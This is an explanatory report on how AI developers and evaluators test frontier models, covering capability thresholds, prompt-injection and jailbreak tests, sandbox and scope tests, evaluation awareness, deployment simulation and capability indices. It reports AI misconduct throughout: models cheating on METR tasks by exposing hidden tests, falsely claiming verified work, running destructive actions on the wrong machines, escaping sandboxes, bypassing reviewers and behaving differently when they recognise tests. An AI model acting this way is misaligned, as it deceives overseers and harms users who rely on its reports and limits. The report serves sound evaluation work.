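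The harness, or agent program, also affected the results. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, closed 52.2% of the gap with one harness and 45.8% with another, though the runs also differed in length, which may explain some of the difference. These results are for earlier models on a related task, so they can't precisely predict GPT-6.2 Astra's score on OpenAI's version.

OpenAI must have had reasons beyond general ability for placing Astra at High and Sol below High. The two models have very similar scores on OpenAI's internal version of a broad capability index, although they differ substantially on a number of other tests. The five research tests are more relevant to the threshold, but the threshold concerns the model's effect on researchers, and a faster training run is only indirect evidence of that. OpenAI also has evidence from its own staff's use of the model, which outsiders can't check.

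A High rating is also far short of fully automated research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it can't yet, based on early evidence from InnovationEval, a test by the research institute Epoch AI. This is consistent with OpenAI's rating, because an assistant can make a researcher much more productive without being able to run the research alone.

### Deciding after a test reaches its limit

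Once a model gets nearly everything on a test right, the test can no longer show that the model falls short of a threshold. Developers then have to look for other evidence or assume that the model has crossed the threshold.

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a product that could operate a computer for its user. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level, and activated the corresponding safeguards. It later treated GPT-5 the same way.

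OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. Preliminary cyber tests were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical capability, so it paused any work with the model that was not being done under stricter security requirements. OpenAI had not rated Astra Critical at that point, and decided on the rating only after further evaluation.

This approach makes sense when waiting is dangerous and the safeguards are not too burdensome. If OpenAI had waited for conclusive proof, staff would have spent weeks using a possibly Critical model under weaker protection. But readers can't tell from a precautionary rating how capable the model is. A model can be rated High in biology because it passed several demanding tests or because nobody could show that it was safe.

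Sometimes a test fails before the model reaches the top score. METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Sol cheated on some tasks, and when METR discarded those attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks.

The resulting estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The top of that range is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider the measurement robust.

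METR still had to judge whether Sol reached the Critical threshold for self-improvement, the point at which a model could do fully automated AI research. It concluded that Sol did not, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, which suggested that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models.

That judgement was reasonable given the evidence available, but METR relied partly on the developer's own scores, and an argument based on the trend works only while the trend continues. By November, METR had found that progress at Anthropic was speeding up.

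### The dispute over Mythos 5.2

METR examined Anthropic's internal research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR published its findings on 5 November.

Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of a general capability index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged more broadly that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in pace, though the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3.

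METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Researchers mostly used the models as assistants, and people stayed in control of the work.

Anthropic published its card for Mythos 5.2 four days later and judged that Autonomy Threat Model 2 did not apply. Mowshowitz thought METR's findings suggested that it did apply. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. Cotra based this on her own reading of the report and the policy.

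Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on how large an acceleration counts as "dramatic" and whether only the part due to AI counts. Suppose AI alone had to double the pace of progress. If Anthropic now moves at 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, just short of the threshold. Repeating this calculation with the ends of METR's confidence interval gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4, so the evidence would be compatible with either answer. If the total acceleration counted and "dramatic" meant somewhat less than double, Anthropic would probably have crossed the threshold.

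There are also reasons to doubt the 1.9 itself. METR notes that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in research as a whole, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Mowshowitz himself notes in his review of GPT-6.2 that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the public version of the index, so part of its faster rise may come from catching up and from a change of focus.

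The estimate also depends on which models METR included. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 in its card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher figure because it added newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. Readers who followed only the public releases would have seen less acceleration than Anthropic's staff did.

Those staff gave a much more dramatic account in informal polls, where users of the most capable internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. For example, a researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the experiment to finish.

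Anthropic's side of the case is harder to assess because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He also promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where Anthropic stood against its own policy.

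McCandlish's concern about helping competitors is reasonable, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would probably help others speed up theirs. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic could not state the factor at which it would consider the threshold crossed, since that number would give competitors very little. Without it, neither Mowshowitz nor Anthropic can show whether Anthropic followed its own rule.

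## How do developers test a model's behaviour?

Developers test whether a model refuses harmful requests, ignores malicious instructions, reports honestly on its work and stays within its permissions. Most of these tests, including OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, use deliberately difficult cases, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting how often a model will fail in ordinary use.

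### Harmful requests

To test for disallowed content, developers give the model a set of hard prompts and have another model grade the answers. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI calls its main metric *not_unsafe*, the share of answers that don't break its policy on a subject such as harassment or sexual content. OpenAI introduced the current prompts because models were scoring close to the maximum on an earlier set.

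A model could get a perfect score for refusing harmful requests by refusing everything, including a nurse's question about a dangerous dose. OpenAI therefore also measures how helpful the model is on legitimate requests. It reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 on both measures.

Some harms develop only over a long conversation. To test for harms involving mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI has a simulated user talk to the model and adapt to its replies. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. This can make a bad conversation look good, since a model that sends 19 safe messages and 1 dangerous message scores 95%.

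OpenAI scores its multi-turn jailbreak test more strictly. If the attacker gets 50 attempts, the model fails if it gives unsafe help in even one. A model with an independent 1% chance of giving unsafe help on each attempt would pass about 61% of the time.

OpenAI also uses a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Half of them come from an attacker model that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training, so a good score on that half is evidence that Astra resists jailbreaks in general. Comparing Astra with older models is less fair, because OpenAI had the attackers write the prompts specifically to defeat those older models.

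### Prompt injection

An agent that summarises a user's email might find a message with instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Prompt injection tests measure whether the model resists such instructions. The table shows scores from the OpenAI card for GPT-5.6, where 1 is the best possible score. Connectors link the model to outside services. The attacks on search and function calling are of the same kind but stronger.

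| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 0.649 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Search and function calling | 0.423 | 0.568 | 0.697 | – | 0.910 |

The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.946 on the second test, so the most capable model in a family isn't always the most resistant. Both tests use known attacks, which developers can train against, but a real attacker can invent new ones.

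OpenAI dropped both tests for GPT-6 Astra and now relies on GPT-Red, a model that it trains to find new attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which are hidden in third-party content, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About 2 in 1,000 attacks therefore succeeded, down from 38. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, so Astra had already been exposed to this kind of attacker.

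Gray Swan's test is a useful check on OpenAI's result. With 15 attempts per scenario, its attacks succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases, and against Sol in 27.0%. Repetition explains part of the difference from OpenAI's result, but a failure rate of 0.21% per attempt would produce only about 3% over 15 independent attempts, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably also harder for Astra to resist. A company whose agent reads messages from strangers should pay more attention to the 8.5% figure, because attackers can try more than once.

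Anthropic also tests its models against attackers that adapt to them. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the Fable 5 card, cites a success rate of 0.41% for such attacks on coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Readers can't use these figures to tell which company's models are safer, because companies test with different attackers and tasks.

### Honesty about the work

An agent may describe a long job in only a few sentences, so the user depends on that description being true. In one test, OpenAI gives a model coding tasks designed to elicit false claims about what it has done or checked. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, the task requires web search but the search tool is unavailable. Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra.

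OpenAI ran these tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage deception. That is reasonable for comparing the models, but it probably makes both look worse than they are in those products.

A grader can't judge honesty from the final message alone. During internal use at OpenAI, Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, when the script had been given the known answer. Anyone who read only the draft would have had no reason to doubt the claim, but the record of the model's actions showed that it was false.

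A model can also be honest in one situation and not in another. Digital Applied reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Yet Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the next version, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more likely to lie when a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) asked it to. The result on code summaries is more relevant to a customer who wants an agent to report its own mistakes, while the result on system prompts is more relevant to someone talking to another company's chatbot.

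### Staying within authorised scope

Anthropic's weakened-sandbox test is the clearest example of a scope test in the recent cards. Mythos 5.2 broke out in 3.1% of scenarios, far less often than its predecessors. Help Net Security also gives rates of 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5. The test has more than 1,800 scenarios, so Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by about four scenarios and are effectively tied.

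Most of these scenarios have no legitimate solution, so a well-behaved model has to accept failure. The test is hard because developers otherwise train models to complete tasks.

OpenAI uses several narrower tests. The table gives each model's failure rate, with the first three tests run at maximum reasoning effort.

| Situation | What counts as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
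| A reviewing model has blocked an action | Retrying the action or getting around the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| The model meets an access error or policy warning | Looking for a way around the barrier | 64% | 19% |
| A hacking exercise is extremely hard, and an easier target sits in the test's own infrastructure | Attacking the easier target | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board carries improper instructions | Following them | 52% | 0% |
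| Workplace software, with ambiguous requests and complex permissions | Causing harm such as a data leak or an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI wrote the tests of blocked actions and warnings after it finished training Astra, so the model can't have learned those particular tasks. Astra's training penalises cheating in general, but OpenAI says it did not create training exercises to match the hacking test, which it based on the Hugging Face incident. Astra's score on that test is therefore fairly good evidence that the training carried over to an unfamiliar situation.

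Zero observed failures do not rule out rare misbehaviour. A model that misbehaved once in every 1,000 tasks would have about a three-in-four chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. OpenAI warns that the hacking result covers only two planted services in an unusual setting and gives limited evidence about other tasks.

In the workplace test, every task had a safe solution. OpenAI repeated the test with its default confirmation policy for users, which tells the model when to ask for approval. Sol's failure rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Even with the policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests. OpenAI deliberately made the situations difficult, but a company would still be wise to limit what an agent can spend.

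### Deployment simulation

Developers can't use any of these tests to predict how often a problem will occur in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI argue that most safety tests cover too few situations, don't represent real use and are easy to recognise as tests. They propose replaying past conversations with the new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents this as an addition to targeted tests, not a replacement.

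The GPT-5.6 card shows how it works in practice:

1. OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, using only those from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It leaves out conversations that include images or other media and draws a random sample from the rest.
2. It removes the last reply in each conversation and has GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one.
3. An automatic grader labels each new reply for violations.
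4. The share of replies with a given label becomes the forecast rate for that violation.
5. OpenAI does the same with GPT-5.5 and compares the two simulated rates, so that flaws affecting both simulations largely cancel out.

OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with Sol would violate its harassment policy. At that rate, a hypothetical service with 100 million turns a day would produce about 8,600 violating replies, before any filtering.

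To test the simulation's accuracy, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's simulated rates with its real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2. If that applied to the harassment forecast, the real rate would be between about 7 and 10 per 100,000. But half of the categories had an error at least that large, and the errors were greatest for rare violations. The check also replayed an old model, which is easier than predicting a new one.

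A better check would compare an earlier forecast with what happened after release. OpenAI couldn't do this fairly for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. It plans to make the comparison possible for future cards.

OpenAI also acknowledges that the grader may be imprecise about rare behaviour and that the mix of conversations changes over time. Even with better grading, the simulation couldn't show where a long conversation would have gone with the new model from the start, because the new model writes only the last reply.

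The simulation predicted two statistically significant changes in disallowed content from GPT-5.5. Sexual violations would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and bad responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient statistical test and did not correct for checking many categories. If nothing had changed in ten categories, such a test would still flag about one of them on average, so either change could be a false alarm.

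The simulation may be better at predicting whether a problem will grow or shrink than at predicting its exact rate. The Decoder reports that the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models.

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the agent may delete a file or call an outside service. OpenAI uses another model to simulate the tools' responses, giving it a copy of the original code and records of earlier tool calls. To test the simulation, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of one real and one simulated record and asked it to pick the real one. Sol chose the simulated record 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

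For coding work inside OpenAI, this method predicted that Sol would take serious unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI counts an action as serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object. When staff began using Sol, monitoring found increases of similar size. This supports the method much more strongly than replaying GPT-5.5 does. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others and may have lost someone's unsaved work.

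For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about 53% fewer serious flags than for Sol. The result applies to use by OpenAI's own staff, and customers may give the model quite different work and permissions.

### Automated auditing

Deployment simulation needs past conversations, which may contain few examples of the rare situations that worry developers most. In automated auditing, one model looks for such situations by probing another over many turns. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists automated auditing as one of its three approaches, along with fixed tests and observation of models in production. Anthropic's 5.2 card devotes a section to an "automated behavioral audit", according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's review.

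Anthropic has released two open-source tools for testing a model's behaviour. With Petri, released in October 2025, a tester describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditor model then plays the user, simulates the results of any tools the tested model calls, and adapts to the tested model's responses. Another model reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception. Bloom, released in December 2025, takes a description of a single behaviour, generates many scenarios that might provoke it, and measures how often and how strongly the behaviour appears.

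Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model will cover up fraud. Petri's auditor model could play a manager who asks for help with the accounts and gradually reveals that the figures are false. Bloom could produce a hundred versions of this scenario with different companies and degrees of pressure, which would give a more reliable estimate of how often the model covers up fraud.

Anthropic released a second version of Petri in January 2026. It is unconfirmed which versions of the two tools are current and whether other developers report results from them in their model cards.

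An audit can find problems that nobody thought to write a fixed test for. But two audits with the same instructions can produce quite different conversations, and a better auditor may find more faults in the same model, so a developer comparing two models should use the same auditor and grader for both. A model can also recognise that an auditor is testing it. When one tried to get Claude Sonnet 4.5 to agree with its politics, the model replied, "I think you're testing me", according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*.

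### How developers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest measure is how often a model says that it suspects a test, either in its reasoning or in its answer. Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did so in about 13% of the automated audits. OpenAI looks for metagaming, a broader category that includes any thought about grading or monitoring. It has a model read the tested model's reasoning, identify any metagaming, and rate from 0 to 100 how badly this undermines the result. For example, thinking about hidden software tests would matter a lot in a programming exam, but much less in a test of whether the model can write in capital letters.

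Counting a model's remarks about being tested can overstate a change in awareness. In audits, Claude Mythos Preview's comments on being tested were about 30% more frequent than Opus 4.6's. Anthropic attributed this more to additional refusals and different wording than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the company's findings.

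The count can also be too low, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. To investigate this, Anthropic examined Sonnet 4.5's internal activity. Transformer reports that patterns associated with "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and became active when the model read emails designed to elicit blackmail. When researchers suppressed such patterns, the model mentioned tests much less, and in some cases it behaved worse. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement.

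Anthropic's 5.2 models and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra both showed more signs than their predecessors of being aware that they were being tested. Mowshowitz expects that, unless OpenAI changes course, future Astra models will always know when they are being tested. That is a strong prediction to make from a few releases, but the trend points that way.

### Why awareness weakens the results

If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its score may not predict what it will do for a customer. In a statement quoted by Transformer, Apollo Research said that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment" because of the model's higher awareness of being tested.

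But awareness doesn't always make a model look better. OpenAI found that models with a lot of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Its experiments suggest that this depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. For example, a model might ignore an access warning because it thinks the warning is part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking them even though its rates differed from those in real use.

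This makes the sandbox results for Mythos 5.2 hard to interpret, but awareness may not fully explain the low rate, because Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate and its output expressed suspicion less often. However, Opus may have recognised the tests without any sign of this in its output, and only an internal examination could rule that out. The two models may also have stayed in the sandbox for different reasons.

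### What developers offer in reply

Developers try to make their tests more realistic. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports almost no metagaming in deployment simulations, which start from real conversations, but much more in impossible coding tasks. A test that is realistic enough for one generation of models may not be for the next, because newer models are better at detecting inconsistent tool responses and invented data.

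Developers also monitor models during training. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour as training proceeds, and investigates when a new problem appears. This covers many more situations than a fixed test. But GPT-5.6 Sol also thought about grading during training, and overall did so slightly more as training went on, so monitoring during training also fails to show how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.

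Developers can also review real transcripts, which avoids the artificial set-up of a test. Anthropic reviews internal transcripts, and its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no deliberate underperformance, openly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception, according to Anthropic's card. Such reviews provide useful evidence about everyday work, but they can't cover situations that haven't come up yet, and a monitor may miss a problem that the model hides. Monitors that read a model's reasoning are valuable, but they become less dependable as models get better at controlling what their reasoning reveals.

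Interpretability research can detect awareness of being tested that a model doesn't express, and the Sonnet 4.5 experiment shows that it can also estimate how much that awareness affects behaviour. Suppressing an internal pattern may change more than the model's suspicion, so a worse result afterwards doesn't prove how the model would behave in real use. Even so, a similar experiment on Mythos 5.2 would do more to explain its 3.1% escape rate than another thousand scenarios that the model might recognise as tests.

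## How are many results combined into one figure?

Launch reports contain dozens of scores, many on tests that didn't exist a year earlier. That makes it hard to say how fast models are improving. METR, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis each give a model a single figure. METR converts test results into hours of human work, Epoch places models and benchmarks on one scale, and Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average of nine tests.

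### METR's time horizon

METR's time-horizon graph is one of the best-known charts in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, calling it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

To draw the graph, METR needs to know how long its tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If METR has no usable times for a task, it generally relies on an expert's estimate. The suite has 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

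Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which is equivalent to:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. METR estimates β and *h* separately for each model. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which *p* is one half whatever the slope.

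Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta} \qquad\text{so}\qquad t_{80\%} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose two models both have a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but the first has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of 0.6. The 80% horizon is 3 hours for the first model and about 71 minutes for the second. METR's March 2026 result for Claude Opus 4.6 is close to the second case, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. A horizon quoted without its success rate is therefore ambiguous, because the 50% and 80% figures for the same model can differ by a factor of about ten.

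For the same invented model, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

A model's "time horizon" refers to how long a task takes a person, and the model usually finishes much sooner. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks fall into which group can achieve a success rate well above 50%.

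The people METR hires also lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day, so a "two-hour task" is closer to what a new freelancer could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

### The end of METR's scale

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

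The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has human times for just five of those, with estimates for the other 26. METR found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, so a task estimated at 8 hours could take 2 hours or 32.

As a model runs out of tasks it can't do, its horizon depends more and more on the shape of the fitted curve. METR demonstrated this with Opus 4.6, which had occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR changed all the results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The easy failures had made the curve shallower, which stretched it further to the right. The 80% horizon nearly doubled instead.

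A few tasks can have a similar effect. Without the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of tasks in which the model has to optimise machine-learning work. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores on them are legitimate.

GPT-5.6 Sol added a different problem. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic agent harness. It counts as cheating any attempt to exploit a bug in the test environment or to use a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

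| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of the values robust. The lowest is the most relevant to a customer, because a program that fools the tests is not finished work. It is less suitable for judging danger, because Sol might have been able to complete some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, and the ability to defeat a test environment is itself a reason for concern.

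### METR's new tasks

METR published a larger update on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on skills relevant to AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added some tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and did worse than people.

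Newsroom America gives no new horizon in hours for any model. Longer tasks should raise the ceiling if METR can find people willing to spend weeks on them or experts who can estimate their length. The open-ended tasks are harder to fit into the method because METR's curve requires each attempt to be scored as a pass or a fail, and the design of an evaluation can be useful in some respects and poor in others.

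The time a task takes a human may also not be a good measure of its difficulty for AI. In its formula, METR assumes that difficulty for a model rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, drops this assumption and re-analyses results for 26 models on 228 tasks. He finds that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

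In METR's January figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of 60 minutes, so most of the growth between them was on the easier part of the scale, while growth since then has been on the harder part. If Fithian is right, a straight line on METR's graph understates how much the recent models have improved compared with their predecessors.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

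Fithian's method draws on item-response theory, which comes from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions together, even when the pupils have not all answered the same questions. Epoch uses the same idea for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with models as the pupils and whole benchmarks as the questions. The basic model has the form:

$$s_{m,b} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

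The expected score *s* of model *m* on benchmark *b* depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*. The slope α shows how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The index can compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models link them. In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and the old benchmark has a difficulty of 0:

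| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 60% | – | 0.41 |
| 2025 model | 90% | 20% | 2.20 |
| 2026 model | – | 70% | 4.43 |

The 2025 model's 90% on the old benchmark puts its capability at 2.20. It scored only 20% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be about 3.58. The 2026 model's 70% on the new benchmark then puts its capability at 4.43. The formula also predicts that the 2026 model would score about 99% on the old benchmark, so testing it there would add little information.

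The example also shows how an error in one model's score can affect another model's capability estimate. If a better harness had raised the 2025 model's score on the new benchmark from 20% to 30%, the new benchmark would look easier, and the 2026 model's estimated capability would drop to 3.89, even though the model and its own score had not changed. Epoch links its models through many benchmarks, so an error in one affects the estimates less than it does here.

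Epoch's published scale is a stretched version of this one, with GPT-5 at exactly 150. In Epoch AI's table of models up to June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3. Their intervals run from about 158 to 169 and 158 to 170, so the 0.3-point difference is not meaningful. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.3, with a much narrower interval of 127 to 133. The newer models' intervals also extend much further above their scores than below, probably because few benchmarks are hard enough to rule out that these models are better than their scores suggest.

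The table gives each model one score regardless of reasoning effort. Opus 4.6 scores 155.55 both with no thinking and at its maximum setting, and GPT-5.5 scores 158.63 at both low and extra-high effort. That is acceptable for tracking what the best models can do, but a customer who runs a model at low effort to save money shouldn't expect the ability that the index implies.

### The developers' own versions

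Anthropic and OpenAI calculate their own versions of the index. OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two rates cover different periods, and a company's version may use different benchmarks or models from Epoch's, so the rates don't show that OpenAI is improving 17% faster than the industry.

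Anthropic uses its version to look for acceleration, and METR's figure of 1.9 times is based on it. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models METR included change the interpretation as well as the number, because their results rule out the possibility that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Results from public models alone would leave that possibility open.

Saying that progress is 1.9 times as fast also assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. In the formula, equal gains in capability multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. In the invented example, one unit takes a model from 50% to 73% on one test, or from 90% to 96% on an easier one. These count as the same amount of progress in the formula, but a company trying to automate its research might value one far more than the other. This choice of scale affects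 the speed-up but not the ranking of models.

METR warned that the speed-up may also be limited to work that is easy to check. Epoch AI likewise found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these fields, which suit reinforcement learning (training by reward) because results can be checked automatically.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

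Artificial Analysis uses simpler arithmetic. It multiplies each test's score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In version 5.0, four categories count for a quarter each:

| Category | Test | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% |
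| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% |

A 10-point gain on FrontierCode raises the index by 1.5 points, while the same gain on AutomationBench raises it by only 0.5. A developer who wanted to rank higher would therefore benefit three times as much from each point gained on FrontierCode, even if its customers cared more about office automation.

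On AA-Omniscience, accuracy counts for 10% of the overall score and avoiding false answers for 5%. A model that used to guess whenever it didn't know could therefore gain up to 5 points by saying "I don't know" instead, without learning any new facts. That would be an improvement for users, but few people would infer it from a higher "intelligence" score.

The average can also make very different models look alike. A model that scored 70 in coding and 50 in each of the other categories would have an index of 55, and so would one that scored 46 in coding and 58 in the others. The first would suit a software company better, and the second would suit almost everyone else. Artificial Analysis publishes its weights, so a customer who has the nine scores can recalculate the index with weights that suit its own work.

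### How a revision changes the score

GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, 53 on version 4.3 and 57 on version 5.0. The score changed because Artificial Analysis changed the set of tests in the index. For example, it now lists FrontierCode 1.1 and Terminal-Bench 2.1 as legacy evaluations and includes later versions of both in the index.

Comparing scores across versions can hide most of a model's improvement. In Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, written in late November, Fable 5.2 leads the index at its maximum effort, but at the next setting down "everyone is tied at 62". If that includes GPT-6.2 Astra, someone who remembered its predecessor's 61 would think OpenAI had gained a single point. Against the 57 on version 5.0, the gain is five points. (OpenAI's launch post cites version 5.0.1, which may account for a little of that.)

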